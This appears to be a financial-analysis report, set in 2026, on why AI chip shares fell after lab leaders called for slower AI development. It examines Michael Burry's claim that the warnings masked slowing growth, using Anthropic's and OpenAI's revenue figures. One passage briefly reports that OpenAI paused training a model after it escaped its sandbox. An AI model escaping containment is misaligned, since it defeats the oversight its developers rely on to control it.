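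None of these people gave extinction as a reason to sell, and neither did anyone else Reuters or 樊 quoted. Roytburg's headline includes the phrase "AI doomsday trade", but the two analysts in the article discussed data centres and competition. Brian Jacobsen, chief economic strategist at Annex Wealth Management, came closest to addressing the danger itself, and he was sceptical. He told 樊 that a persuasive case for caution should rest on evidence, not fear, and warned against confident predictions of outcomes that nobody can quantify.

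Strategists and fund managers may have feared human extinction without saying so. Strategists are paid to discuss things their clients can trade on, and a fund manager might be embarrassed to tell a reporter that she sold Nvidia for that reason. Still, their comments, together with the small fall in the broad market, support the slowdown claim more than the catastrophe claim.

Another limitation, which also affects the slowdown claim, is that none of the investors quoted by Reuters said they had sold. They were describing what they thought other people were doing, and Michael Bruun of Goldman Sachs Alternatives was looking for more AI investments. Sosnick had also been expecting trouble long before the essay. In July, in Axios' *Investors blink on the AI trade* (2026), he described the movements in chip shares as "parabolic" and said such moves tend to end "unpredictably and in an ugly manner".

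### Doubts that anyone would slow down

Many of the same analysts doubted that the labs would do what their leaders proposed. Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson pointed out that no lab had announced a halt to training. In his view either everyone races or everyone agrees to slow down, and "until they say that, they're not actually slowing down". Altman's post early on Monday that pacing did not mean stopping gave this reading some support. Chuck Carlson of Horizon Investment Services told Reuters that he would need to see "something concrete", such as cancelled orders or data centre contracts.

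Luria's point is a good reason to think the sellers were mistaken, but a weaker reason to think they sold for some other cause, because investors don't wait for an announcement if they think one has become more likely. Madison Rezaei, an analyst at Bernstein, accepted that nobody had called for lower capex or an end to training, but still reported that "many investors have started to question what happens if training slows" (Moadel (2026), in *Memory Stocks Lead AI Selloff*).

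Deutsche Bank's analysts found it hard to imagine companies stepping back voluntarily while rivals pushed ahead, and thought the investment boom was unlikely to cool soon. The technology analyst Dan Ives wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up. On that view, a slowdown at the leading labs would mostly change who buys the chips. People in the chip industry seem to have agreed. Liu (2026) reported in *Amodei's AI slowdown call is unlikely to dent chip demand* that they expected demand for AI infrastructure to keep rising.

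Competition stops a company from slowing down alone. The best reply is that the leaders had just taken a step towards removing this obstacle, since Altman and Musk had agreed with Amodei within a day and Altman had hinted at a pact. This reply works for the leading American labs but not for Meta or Chinese developers, who had promised nothing.

James Ooi, a market strategist at Tiger Brokers, questioned whether slower training would matter much to chipmakers. He said the next phase of demand might depend less on how often labs train new models than on how intensively people use existing ones. Bernstein's analysts made much the same point. It is the most damaging objection to step 3 because it would hold even if every lab kept its word.

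But use and progress are hard to separate. Customers have been giving AI systems more work partly because each generation can do things the last one could not. If models improved more slowly, the number of tasks worth giving them would also grow more slowly, and demand for chips to run them might later slow too. Nobody could have measured that link over a weekend, so an investor who was unsure about it had some reason to cut her estimate of future orders, though less reason than if all the chips were used for training.

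### How a small chance can move a price

Despite these doubts, a real slowdown may still happen, and a share price can fall on that possibility alone. The hypothetical chip supplier in the previous section lost 6% of its value on a one-in-three chance of losing a year of fast growth. A harsher slowdown could cause the same fall even if it were less likely.

Reuters noted that even after Monday the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was up nearly 60% for the year. If a real slowdown would wipe out that whole gain, a loss of about 37%, the probability of a slowdown would have to rise by 16 percentage points to account for Monday's fall of about 6% (0.16 × 37%).

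That is still a large change of mind for one weekend, given how many analysts thought a slowdown unlikely. The safety explanation is easier to believe if something amplified the effect of the warnings, and profit-taking is an obvious candidate. For investors who had made 60% in a year, a small increase in the risk of holding on was enough reason to sell, even if they weren't convinced a slowdown was coming.

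Memory makers were also vulnerable to oversupply. Samsung and SK Hynix planned to spend more than $500 billion on new chip plants in South Korea, and Kioxia and SanDisk more than $31 billion on plants in Japan. Chanana warned of a possible glut if this capacity arrived before demand, including in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor. A one-year delay in orders costs a supplier little if it can wait, but much more if new factories open during that year and push down the price of everything they make. In early trading, a fund of memory shares was down 7%, against 2% for a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100, according to Moadel.

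AI shares had also fallen on doubts about spending before anyone cut it. In early 2025, a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek made investors question whether labs needed so many chips, and AI shares dropped sharply before recovering. *AI bubble fears* (Burton, 2026) links a similar fall in November 2026 to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections and the fear that it would lead to an AI slowdown. This time the threat came from politicians instead of the labs. If Burton is right about the cause, a change in the odds of a slowdown was again enough to move prices.

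### Explanations written within hours

Reporters had little time to find out why people were selling on 14 September. Moadel's account of the fall in memory shares appeared at 9:18 am, twelve minutes before the New York exchanges opened. *Stocks Slip on AI Safety Worries, Rising Oil Prices* (Venema, 2026) appeared eight minutes after the exchanges closed, with two causes in its headline. Nobody can survey sellers that quickly. A reporter can compare the day's news with the shares that fell, call a few strategists and write down the most plausible connection.

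That method can use almost any fact to explain either a rise or a fall. On Monday morning, Richard Tang of the bank Julius Baer told Now Finance that American shares had risen on Friday because traders put the chance of an interest rate rise that week at about 90%, which removed some uncertainty and let investors be more optimistic. After shares fell on Monday, Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) listed nearly the same probability, 88%, among the pressures on the market.

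Agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them share sources. 凤凰网 was retelling a Reuters story, and several reports carry the same remarks by Chanana. A dozen articles that attribute the fall to Amodei's essay may rely on two or three newsrooms and a handful of strategists.

Earlier falls in 2026 are a better check, since chip shares dropped steeply several times that summer without the labs calling for a slowdown. When Micron shares lost 13.2% in a day in June, Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* (2026) attributed the slump to "all kinds of reasons". On 28 July the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index was down 6% at one point, although Fortune (2026) noted that memory prices were still rising.

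The fall at the start of July looked even more like September's. AI suppliers dropped sharply while the S&P 500 lost only 0.2%. Axios (2026) said the cause was hard to identify, and suggested either a report that Meta planned to sell its excess data centre capacity or an ordinary drop in shares that had risen too fast. Chip shares could therefore fall steeply on a calm day for the rest of the market without a warning from Amodei.

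The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index rarely fell as much as it did on 14 September. It traded on 51 days from 1 July to 11 September, and closed down by at least that much only on the first. On those figures, the chance of such a fall on any given day was about one in fifty, so it would be quite a coincidence for one to come on the first trading day after the call for a slowdown. The odds of a bad day were probably higher than usual that Monday, because oil was rising and a decision on interest rates was due on Wednesday. The calculation also cannot separate the effect of Amodei's essay from that of OpenAI's delayed listing.

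## Michael Burry's case that the warnings covered for slowing growth

Michael Burry thought the leaders of the AI labs had selfish reasons for calling for a slowdown, one of which was that the labs' growth was slowing and they needed an excuse. Most of the analysts who spoke to reporters on 14 September took the call at face value and asked how it would affect chip orders.

Burry became famous when the film *The Big Short* depicted his bet against American housing. Lu (2025), in *'Big Short' Investor Michael Burry's $1.5 Billion Bet Against AI*, called him a "tireless perma-bear", an investor who nearly always expects prices to fall. Such an investor will sometimes be right, so his success in 2008 is weak evidence that he is right about AI.

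His bets against AI became public in November 2025. Ren (2025), in *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?*, described regulatory filings in which his firm, Scion Asset Management, disclosed put options on Nvidia and the data analytics company Palantir. A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a set date, so it gains value when the share falls. Lu reported that the options covered a million Nvidia shares, then worth $187 million, and five million Palantir shares, worth $912 million. Options usually cost a small fraction of the value of the shares they cover, so Burry was risking much less than $1.1 billion. (The $1.5 billion in Lu's headline is the same sum in Australian dollars.)

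By September 2026, outsiders could not check what Burry held. He had deregistered Scion in November 2025 (Fortune, 2025), which ended its public filings. According to INDmoney, the last filing covered 30 September 2025, and Burry now publishes only the trades he selects, in a paid newsletter, *Cassandra Unchained*.

By his own account, Burry was still betting against Nvidia and Palantir, though less heavily than before. *Michael Burry Buys (NASDAQ: NVDA) Calls As A Hedge* (Prior, 2026) reported that in late August he bought some protection against a rise in Nvidia's shares and added to his short positions in Oracle, Palantir, the neocloud Nebius and the machinery maker Caterpillar. On Wednesday 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, he wrote that he had reduced every position that month. 龙, in *撤退信号？*, reported that he had closed his Nvidia and Palantir put options due to expire in December,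 because options lose value as they near expiry. Palantir was still his second-largest short position and Nvidia his fourth-largest.

So Burry evidently did not expect the labs to bring prices down within days. He still stood to gain if AI shares fell, so he had an interest in people believing his account, as the labs' leaders had in people believing theirs.

Burry's main case against Nvidia was about its customers' accounting, not safety. Many technology companies spread the cost of Nvidia's chips over six years, but Burry thinks the chips are useful for only two or three. Spreading the cost of $6 billion of chips over six years instead of three lowers the annual expense from $2 billion to $1 billion, which adds $1 billion to profit in each of the first three years.

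Recent evidence has gone against Burry on this. 龙 reported that CoreWeave had just signed a contract to rent out A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, until 2029. Rents for the newer H100 had risen 22%, a figure Jensen Huang shared to refute Burry. But high rents during a shortage do not show what old chips will earn if demand weakens, as Burry expects.

### The post of 13 September

Burry wrote his post on X on the night of Sunday 13 September. Griffing (2026), in *‘Big Short’ Maven Michael Burry Argues AI Companies Are Hyping Panic*, reproduced it in full. Burry called it "self-serving" for executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and "big hyperscalers" to talk of slowing down, and gave four reasons:

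1. Large language models (LLMs), the systems these labs build, are not AI and will not become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can match people across the whole range of mental work. There is therefore nothing to slow down.
2. Competitors are catching up fast, and a slowdown would help the companies already in front.
3. A company needs hype to sell its shares in an IPO, and "we are so awesome it could become dangerous" is hype.
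4. The warnings are "cover for real uncontrollable slowing growth" at a time when the IPOs look likely to slip.

Burry was explaining the leaders' motives. He wrote hours before New York opened on Monday, so he could not have been explaining that day's fall in American shares, and he did not mention share prices in any of his four reasons. Asian shares may already have been falling when he wrote, because Tokyo and Seoul opened at 8 pm New York time on Sunday.

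If Burry was right that growth was slowing, investors had good reason to sell AI shares, but some coverage obscured this. Insider Monkey's *Michael Burry Is Pushing Back on AI-Slowdown Calls*, published on Monday afternoon, set out his argument and then added that AI shares "sold off anyway", as if his scepticism should have supported their prices.

An argument he made in July is more useful for explaining the fall. The Miami Herald described two charts he published during that month's slump in chip shares. One showed that shares of AI chipmakers had risen much faster than those of the hyperscalers that buy their chips. The other showed the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index near the top of its fifteen-year range relative to the profits analysts expected. Shares priced that high can fall sharply on modest bad news of any kind, whether about safety or revenue.

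Griffing noted that Burry's post echoed President Trump, who was calling the alarm about AI a hoax. Burry and Trump both thought the leaders were insincere, but they agreed on little else, since Trump was boasting of America's lead in AI and Burry thinks the boom is a bubble.

Two of Burry's reasons depend on a coming IPO, so they can apply only to OpenAI and Anthropic. The hyperscalers went public long ago, and Elon Musk, who also backed the call, had already taken SpaceX public. If Musk and Satya Nadella had selfish motives, they must have been different from these two.

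### Whether there is anything to slow down

Burry's remark that LLMs are not AI is partly a dispute about words. Griffing took him to mean that they are still only tools for predicting text. Someone who uses "intelligence" to mean only independent thought can say that LLMs lack it, but the botnet Amodei feared would do the same damage whether or not the agents behind it could think.

AI development could still be slowed even if no LLM ever becomes AGI, because labs can train new models less often and test them for longer.

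Burry may instead have meant that LLMs are nearing the limit of what they can do, so progress will soon slow by itself and the leaders are claiming credit for the slowdown in advance. That would connect the points in his post, because labs whose models have stopped improving cannot stay ahead of their competitors, and their customers have little reason to pay extra for the newest model.

The AI results of 2026 are strong evidence against such a limit. On 8 September, five days before the post, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. About 10,000 of its AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In October, one of Anthropic's internal models found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that overturned a basic assumption of theoretical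 computer science, according to the company's paper *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research, as Amodei had said in September. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't fully check the estimate.

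METR published its estimate eight weeks after Burry's post, so he could not have cited it. The estimate still seriously weakens the claim that there was nothing to slow.

Burry could accept all of this and keep the rest of his case. A lab's revenue can disappoint even as its models improve quickly, if competitors' models improve as quickly and everyone has to cut prices. He seems to have expected this since at least June, when, according to NDTV, he called Anthropic's models "far too expensive", predicted that computing power would become a commodity like internet access, and described the current boom as "a false demand signal".

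### Who would gain from a speed limit

Burry expected cheap open-source models to challenge the frontier labs' expensive ones, according to 新浪网's *《大空头》原型Burry：“我们AI强大到危险”是炒作* (2026). If he is right, the leading labs would like their competitors to slow down. Whether Amodei's proposal would slow those competitors depends on who would have to obey it.

Suppose models could be scored on a single scale. The leading lab's best model scores 100 and improves by 20 points a year, while a smaller competitor's scores 80 and improves by 30. The table shows what would happen if improvement were limited to 10 points a year.

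| Who must obey the limit | Leader's yearly gain | Competitor's yearly gain | Competitor catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 30 | after two years |
| The leader only | 10 | 30 | after one year |
| Both | 10 | 10 | never |

A limit on every lab would fully protect the leader's position, while a limit on the leader alone would halve its remaining time in front. The table's last row would apply among American labs that accepted Amodei's common limits, so their order would freeze. The row above would apply to Chinese developers unless their government joined, which Amodei doubted. It would also apply to Meta if it stayed out.

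Burry's argument is therefore much stronger as a criticism of a future law than of the voluntary pact on offer in September. Under a voluntary pact, Meta and others would be more likely to catch up, as Dan Ives expected.

Using outside evaluators could also give large companies an advantage, because evaluators cost roughly the same whatever the size of the lab. A team costing $20 million a year would take 0.2% of revenue at a lab with sales of $10 billion and 20% at one with sales of $100 million. Amodei asked only frontier labs to admit evaluators, so a small company would avoid the cost until it came close to the frontier. The principles for legislation he proposed in November also concerned frontier labs. Much would depend on how lawmakers defined a frontier lab and who advised them. Brian Jacobsen's call for evidence instead of fear is also relevant, because established companies have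 more room to shape the rules when the danger is vaguely defined.

Someone can benefit from a proposal without having made it for that reason. Amodei's unconditional promise to admit evaluators placed a small burden on his own company and none on others, so it is slight evidence against a self-interested motive.

An investor who accepted Burry's suspicion of a cosy pact between the leading labs would have had good reason to sell chip shares on Monday. Labs buy so many chips partly because each fears falling behind. If they agreed on a common pace, each could spend less without losing its place, and their profits would rise at the expense of Nvidia and other suppliers. The fall in chip shares therefore cannot show whether investors thought the labs were public-spirited or protecting their position.

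### Danger as advertising

Burry had been worried about the IPOs since the spring. In May, Benzinga reported that he had compared the planned listings of SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI with the dot-com boom. He thought the three could raise at least as much, adjusted for inflation, as roughly 300 internet, technology, media and telecoms companies had raised in 2000. Anthropic alone could raise as much as $100 billion, according to 新浪网, and a company trying to sell that many shares has a strong reason to impress people.

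The warnings could have been hype even though share prices fell, because the shares that fell belonged to chipmakers, not to the labs that issued the warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI had no listed shares, so nobody could see whether the warnings had made investors want them more. A warning that a lab's product is astonishingly powerful but should be developed more slowly could raise the lab's value and lower the value of its suppliers.

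SoftBank's fall doesn't count against the hype argument either, because the delay to OpenAI's listing would have hurt its shares anyway.

A better objection is that the warnings were an expensive way to advertise. Investors in a young company are paying for growth, and Amodei was telling them that his product should improve more slowly. A one-year delay in growth lowered the value of the hypothetical chip supplier earlier in this report by 4%. If Anthropic's value fell by the same proportion, it would lose $80 billion from the $2 trillion in one estimate. Talk of catastrophe also invites lawsuits and regulation. To be worthwhile as advertising, the warnings would have to add more than all this to what investors thought the company was worth.

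OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof the same week, showing investors how powerful its models were without promising to slow anything down.

Anthropic repeated its warnings to prospective investors. According to TechSpot's *"The Big Short" investor says he's rooting for a crash* (2026), its IPO prospectus acknowledged that its AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. This doesn't favor Burry's account over Amodei's, because the passage could reflect fear, boasting or legal advice, since companies list risks in prospectuses partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

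Burry's claims about hype and cover are consistent if he meant that a single message could serve both purposes. A company uses hype to make investors expect fast growth, and cover to make them forgive slow growth. Saying "We could go faster but have chosen not to" could do both, because it makes the product look good and excuses the sales figures. A restaurant with empty tables might likewise announce that it has limited bookings to protect quality.

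Safety warnings could serve as an excuse for slowing growth only until somebody saw the accounts. A company preparing an IPO has to publish its accounts, and Anthropic's prospectus was public by 1 October, less than three weeks after the essay. Amodei would have been giving investors a false reason for weak growth just before giving them the figures to check it. OpenAI had no such deadline, so Burry's argument is more plausible for Altman than for Amodei.

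### One delayed IPO and one that went ahead

The dates partly support Burry's suspicion about OpenAI's delay, which Altman attributed to safety. OpenAI was already leaning towards 2027 in June, before the lab employees' open letter in July and three months before Coxon resigned. Safety therefore can't have been the whole reason for the delay, and Altman may have added it later because it sounded respectable.

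But SpaceX's IPO was a leading consideration in June, and a company that sees a comparable share sale go badly has an ordinary reason to wait, even if its own business is thriving.

新浪网 wrote that OpenAI had a motive to delay because it had reportedly lost tens of billions of dollars in 2025 and its revenue might be slowing. A company with disappointing figures gains by keeping them private for longer, but one with excellent figures might also wait if it didn't urgently need money. Without the figures, the delay is therefore only slight evidence of weakness at OpenAI.

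Anthropic is harder for Burry's argument to explain. Amodei wrote the essay that started the debate, but his company was not delaying its IPO. Its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said it was on track for a second straight quarter of operating profit on the company's adjusted measure, which excludes some costs. By early October, according to TechSpot, people expected it to list after the November midterm elections.

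| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who spoke | Altman, who agreed with Amodei the same day | Amodei, who made the call |
| IPO plan in mid-September | Not in 2026 | Preparing to list |
| Signs of a delay before September | Reports in June of a move to 2027 | None reported then |
| What a cover story would have to hide | The reason for the delay | Weak growth, just before publishing the accounts |

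Burry's claim that the warnings were cover is much weaker because OpenAI, the company with a delay to explain, followed Anthropic in making the call. Altman could still have used Amodei's essay as an excuse for a decision he had already made. Burry would then be right that Altman used the warnings as cover, but wrong about where they came from.

Burry himself soon wrote as though weak growth would not postpone the two IPOs and only a crash could stop them. In late September he said that stock markets should "tank hard" so that neither company could list, because the two would "suck up" and destroy trillions of dollars of capital. When another user wrote that a crash would keep Skynet, the hostile AI in the *Terminator* films, from having an IPO, Burry agreed.

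### Whether the concern came first

Altman and Amodei warned about the dangers of AI years before growth slowed, which makes the timing of the 2026 warnings less damning. In 2023, when neither of their companies was close to an IPO, both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. A cynic can answer that they were raising private money at the time and that the hype started early, but accepting that answer means abandoning the claim that slowing growth in 2026 prompted the warnings.

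In September they asked for a slower pace for the first time, but here too other people at the labs had gone first, including the 1,134 employees who signed the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Few of those employees can have seen their companies' accounts, so it would be strange if they had been recruited to cover for slowing growth. Many of them presumably owned shares in their employers and would lose money if growth slowed. Coxon went further and gave up his job.

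Some talk of weak growth came before the letter, though. On 8 June, the technology writer Ed Zitron published *AI Is Slowing Down* (Zitron, 2026), a title that would also fit Burry's post. Worries about both safety and growth were circulating by the summer, so a leader who spoke in September could have been responding to either.

新浪网 based its case against Amodei mainly on his actions, which are better evidence than dates. It said he talked at length about the threat from AI but showed no sign of slowing down. It found it hard to believe that he would hurry to raise perhaps $100 billion to develop more models if he really feared human extinction.

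This argument overlooks the race between the labs that Coxon had complained about. A leader who expects competitors to pull ahead if he stops will keep building however frightened he is, and will ask for everyone to slow down together, as Amodei did. That reasoning may be a rationalisation, but it means observers can learn very little about a leader's fears from his decision to keep building.

An example with invented numbers shows how little a lab's decision to keep building can reveal about its leader's sincerity. Suppose an observer thinks the leader is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. She is certain that an insincere leader would keep building, and thinks there is a 90% chance that a sincere one would too, because of the race. When she sees the lab carry on, her estimate that he is sincere should fall only from 50% to 47%. If she thought half of all sincere leaders would stop,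 it would fall to 33%. Amodei's critics and defenders disagree largely about how likely a sincere leader would be to keep building.

Pausing a model's training is better evidence of real concern than an essay, because it costs money and lets competitors gain ground. TechSpot reported that OpenAI had paused the training of one of its latest models after it escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. But a company with no fear of extinction would also want to stop a model that had escaped, if only because it might attack someone's servers and get the company sued. The pause would be stronger evidence if it came before the public pressure of September, but TechSpot doesn't give a date for it.

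Amodei kept calling for slower AI development after the idea had become unpopular with the White House and with investors in chipmakers. He repeated the call on Tuesday 15 September at a conference in San Francisco, where Jensen Huang instead advised people to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)). Huang's view was predictable because he sells chips. It was harder to predict Amodei's from his financial interests, since he was about to ask the public to invest in a company whose growth depends on better models.

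None of this rules out mixed motives. Amodei could have been frightened by his own models and also aware that a slowdown would suit Anthropic, and Altman could have been worried about safety and glad of a reason to postpone. Burry's stronger charge requires that growth was slowing by 12 September, that the leaders knew it, and that this knowledge led them to speak. His post gave no revenue figures. In late October he criticised Anthropic's IPO filing, and according to a headline in Mark (2026), *Wow, Morgan Stanley is actually telling the truth! We must be close*, he called the whole AI boom "catastrophically vulnerable". But a boom can be vulnerable while sales are still accelerating, so his claim that the warnings were a cover depends on whether the labs' revenue growth was slowing that summer.

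## What the revenue figures showed, then and later

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's revenue growth was slowing while OpenAI's was picking up. Neither company had published accounts when chip shares fell on 14 September, but a careful reader could have worked out both trends from press reports of their private figures.

### What investors could see by 14 September

Doubts about OpenAI's growth spread in the spring, after a report that it had missed some internal targets for revenue and users. On 1 June, Fortune (2026) cited the report and the reply from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, who said the company was meeting its objectives and saw a "vertical wall of demand".

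OpenAI's second-quarter figures gave the doubters more support. The *Wall Street Journal* obtained them in August, after OpenAI gave them to its investors, and CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026) reported them. Revenue rose 18%, from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second. The operating loss, the amount by which running costs exceed revenue, grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Revenue had grown 35.7% in the first quarter, according to 张's *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (2026), so the growth rate roughly halved.

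Price was part of the trouble. Business customers were watching their AI bills and moving work to cheap Chinese models, and OpenAI had cut the prices of its two newest models by 20% and 80%. Companies had been complaining about the cost of AI since at least June, when Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might suffer most because it depended on business customers.

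Weak revenue at OpenAI mattered to chipmakers because the company had promised to buy so much computing power. 张 put its irrevocable commitments at about $665 billion by 2030, roughly 25 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. If sales fell well short of plan, suppliers might not receive all the money.

AI shares may already have reacted to OpenAI's second-quarter results in August. 每经网's *OpenAI二季度营收67亿美元，环比增长18%但亏损扩大* (2026) appeared beside a headline saying that memory and optical shares had fallen sharply and the Nasdaq had dropped more than 1%. 张 thought the results had hurt sentiment across the whole AI sector. But 每经网 published them about three hours after New York closed, so the news may have come too late to cause that day's fall.

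Anthropic looked much healthier. In mid-August, Lipschultz and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*, reported on documents the company was showing to prospective investors. Revenue rose from $787 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and more than $11.5 billion in the second, when Anthropic had expected $10.9 billion.

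The documents also showed an operating profit on Anthropic's adjusted measure. CBINEWS noted that nobody outside the company knew how Anthropic had made the adjustment, and that in earlier talks with investors Anthropic had excluded share-based pay. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* pointed out that no public document yet contained audited figures for growth or profit margins.

The chip suppliers' news was good. Nvidia's shares had jumped in late August on its forecast of fast growth. The hyperscalers' results were more mixed. According to 每经网's July headlines, Alphabet's free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) had fallen to minus $5.9 billion in the second quarter. Before trading opened on 30 July, Microsoft's shares were up more than 8% and Meta's were down nearly 9%. The hyperscalers were still buying chips, but investors had begun to ask which of them could afford to keep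 doing so.

### A forecast anyone could have made in August

AI labs often quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Dividing a mid-quarter run rate by four gives a rough estimate of that quarter's revenue. Anthropic's run rate crossed $47 billion in May, which implies about $11.8 billion for the second quarter. Actual revenue was $11.6 billion.

By 19 August, halfway through the third quarter, new revenue run rates for both labs were public. Anthropic's had passed $65 billion, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026), and OpenAI's was more than $40 billion, according to Lipschultz and Metz.

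| | Second-quarter revenue | Run rate public in August | Third-quarter revenue it implied | Third-quarter revenue disclosed in November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $11.6bn | over $65bn | over $16.3bn | $17.0bn |
| OpenAI | $6.7bn | over $40bn | over $10bn | $10.0bn |

An investor who did this calculation in August would have expected Anthropic's quarterly growth to fall from more than 140% to a little over 40%, and OpenAI's to rise from 18% to about 50%. Both estimates would have been nearly right. The method is crude, since the two labs may calculate run rates differently and either could base its figure on an unusually good month. Still, the evidence of Anthropic's slowdown was public, and by 14 September investors had had almost four weeks to price it in.

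OpenAI's recovery was public too. CBINEWS reported that the company had told investors its growth had picked up since it released new models in July. 张 put the rise in its annualised revenue that month at about 20%.

### What Anthropic's filings revealed

The press had described parts of Anthropic's prospectus by early October, but the public could not read the document until Anthropic (2026) announced its S-1 on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's essay. The financial accounts in that version, which Michael Burry criticised in late October, stopped at 30 June, before growth slowed.

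Anthropic published its third-quarter figures on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact figures for the second and third quarters and for the first half of the year. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the first-half figures gives those for the first quarter.

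| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Revenue added | Operating profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4,731m | – | – | −$1,667m |
| Second | $11,555m | 144% | $6,824m | +$974m |
| Third | $16,956m | 47% | $5,401m | −$567m |

The best evidence in the filing for Burry's view is that Anthropic added a fifth less revenue, in dollars, than it had added the quarter before. Its growth rate also fell, but that proves little by itself, because the same dollar increase is a smaller percentage of a bigger company's revenue.

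Growth of 47% a quarter is still very fast, enough to multiply revenue by about 4.6 in a year. Another year at 144% a quarter would have multiplied revenue by nearly 36, to more than $400 billion a quarter, so growth had to slow soon whatever customers thought of the product.

Competition explains some of the slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by 52%, or $6.0 billion, still less than in the second quarter. The true effect was probably smaller, since lower prices presumably encouraged customers to use the models more. Burry was right to expect falling prices, but price cuts account for less than half of the shortfall.

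Anthropic also seems to have been short of computing power. It spent $5.0 billion in the quarter on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term ones. Paying extra for computing at short notice suggests that its customers were not losing interest, although some of the computing may have been for training new models.

The filing gave chip suppliers little cause for alarm, since a company planning to cut its orders would not have been signing contracts as large as Anthropic's. Its spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, totaled $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The commitment to Google's cloud service alone was $6.8 billion higher than in the version filed a week earlier.

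### Reading the losses

Anthropic returned to an operating loss, of $567 million, because its costs included a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, correctly expected in September another adjusted operating profit. That profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion because sales grew, even though the adjusted margin (profit as a share of revenue) fell from 19% to 15%.

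The net loss of $23.3 billion is even less useful as a guide to the business. Most of it came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When a company becomes more valuable, the shares it may owe are worth more, and it must record the increase as a loss even though it has paid no cash. Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, of which $94 billion was an accounting adjustment related to its financing. That loss mostly reflected the company's rising value rather than collapsing demand.

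In November, OpenAI told investors that its third-quarter revenue had risen nearly 50% to $10 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributed the increase to demand for OpenAI's newer models and business products. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

The $10.9 billion loss excludes pay in shares, so it can't be compared directly with the $12.3 billion loss reported for the second quarter. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) put that pay at $2.6 billion, which brings the comparable loss to about $13.5 billion. OpenAI's total loss grew, but its adjusted loss per dollar of sales fell from $1.50 to $1.09.

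Suppliers care about the labs' total business more than about which lab is ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI together added about $7.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter and $8.7 billion in the third. Their combined growth rate fell from 75% to 48%, but in dollars their growth increased during the very quarter in which chip shares fell. (The sum is approximate, because the two companies may not count revenue in the same way.)

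### What the leaders knew when they spoke

Anthropic's growth was slowing by 12 September, and Amodei almost certainly knew. By then, 74 of the quarter's 92 days had passed. Most of the company's revenue came from charging for tokens, the small units of text that models process, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). A company that charges by use can track its sales almost daily.

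Amodei also wrote during a weak spell. Nolan (2026) gave Anthropic's run rate as roughly $71 billion in late September and $81 billion at the end of October in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*. These and the earlier figures give a rough growth rate for each part of the summer and autumn.

| Period in 2026 | Run rate at start and end | Approximate growth per month |
|---|---|---|
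| May to mid-August | $47bn to $65bn | 11% |
| Mid-August to late September | $65bn to $71bn | 7% |
| Late September to end of October | $71bn to $81bn | 13% |

The August figure was a minimum. If the true figure was higher, growth between then and late September was even slower. Many business customers are also on holiday in August, so Amodei may have seen only a seasonal slowdown. Even so, if he wanted an excuse for slow growth, he would have wanted it most in early September.

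The planned timing of the IPO makes the motive a little more plausible. On 5 September, Gulf Times' *Anthropic IPO launch said to shift towards mid-October* (2026) carried a Reuters report that Anthropic hoped to list days before the midterm elections of 3 November. On that schedule, it might have sold its shares on accounts that ended on 30 June, like those in its first public filing. Companies usually publish at least preliminary figures for a quarter that has just ended, but Amodei had some chance of completing the sale before anyone could study the third quarter in full. The sale was later delayed to mid-November, and buyers had the full figures about two weeks before they had to decide.

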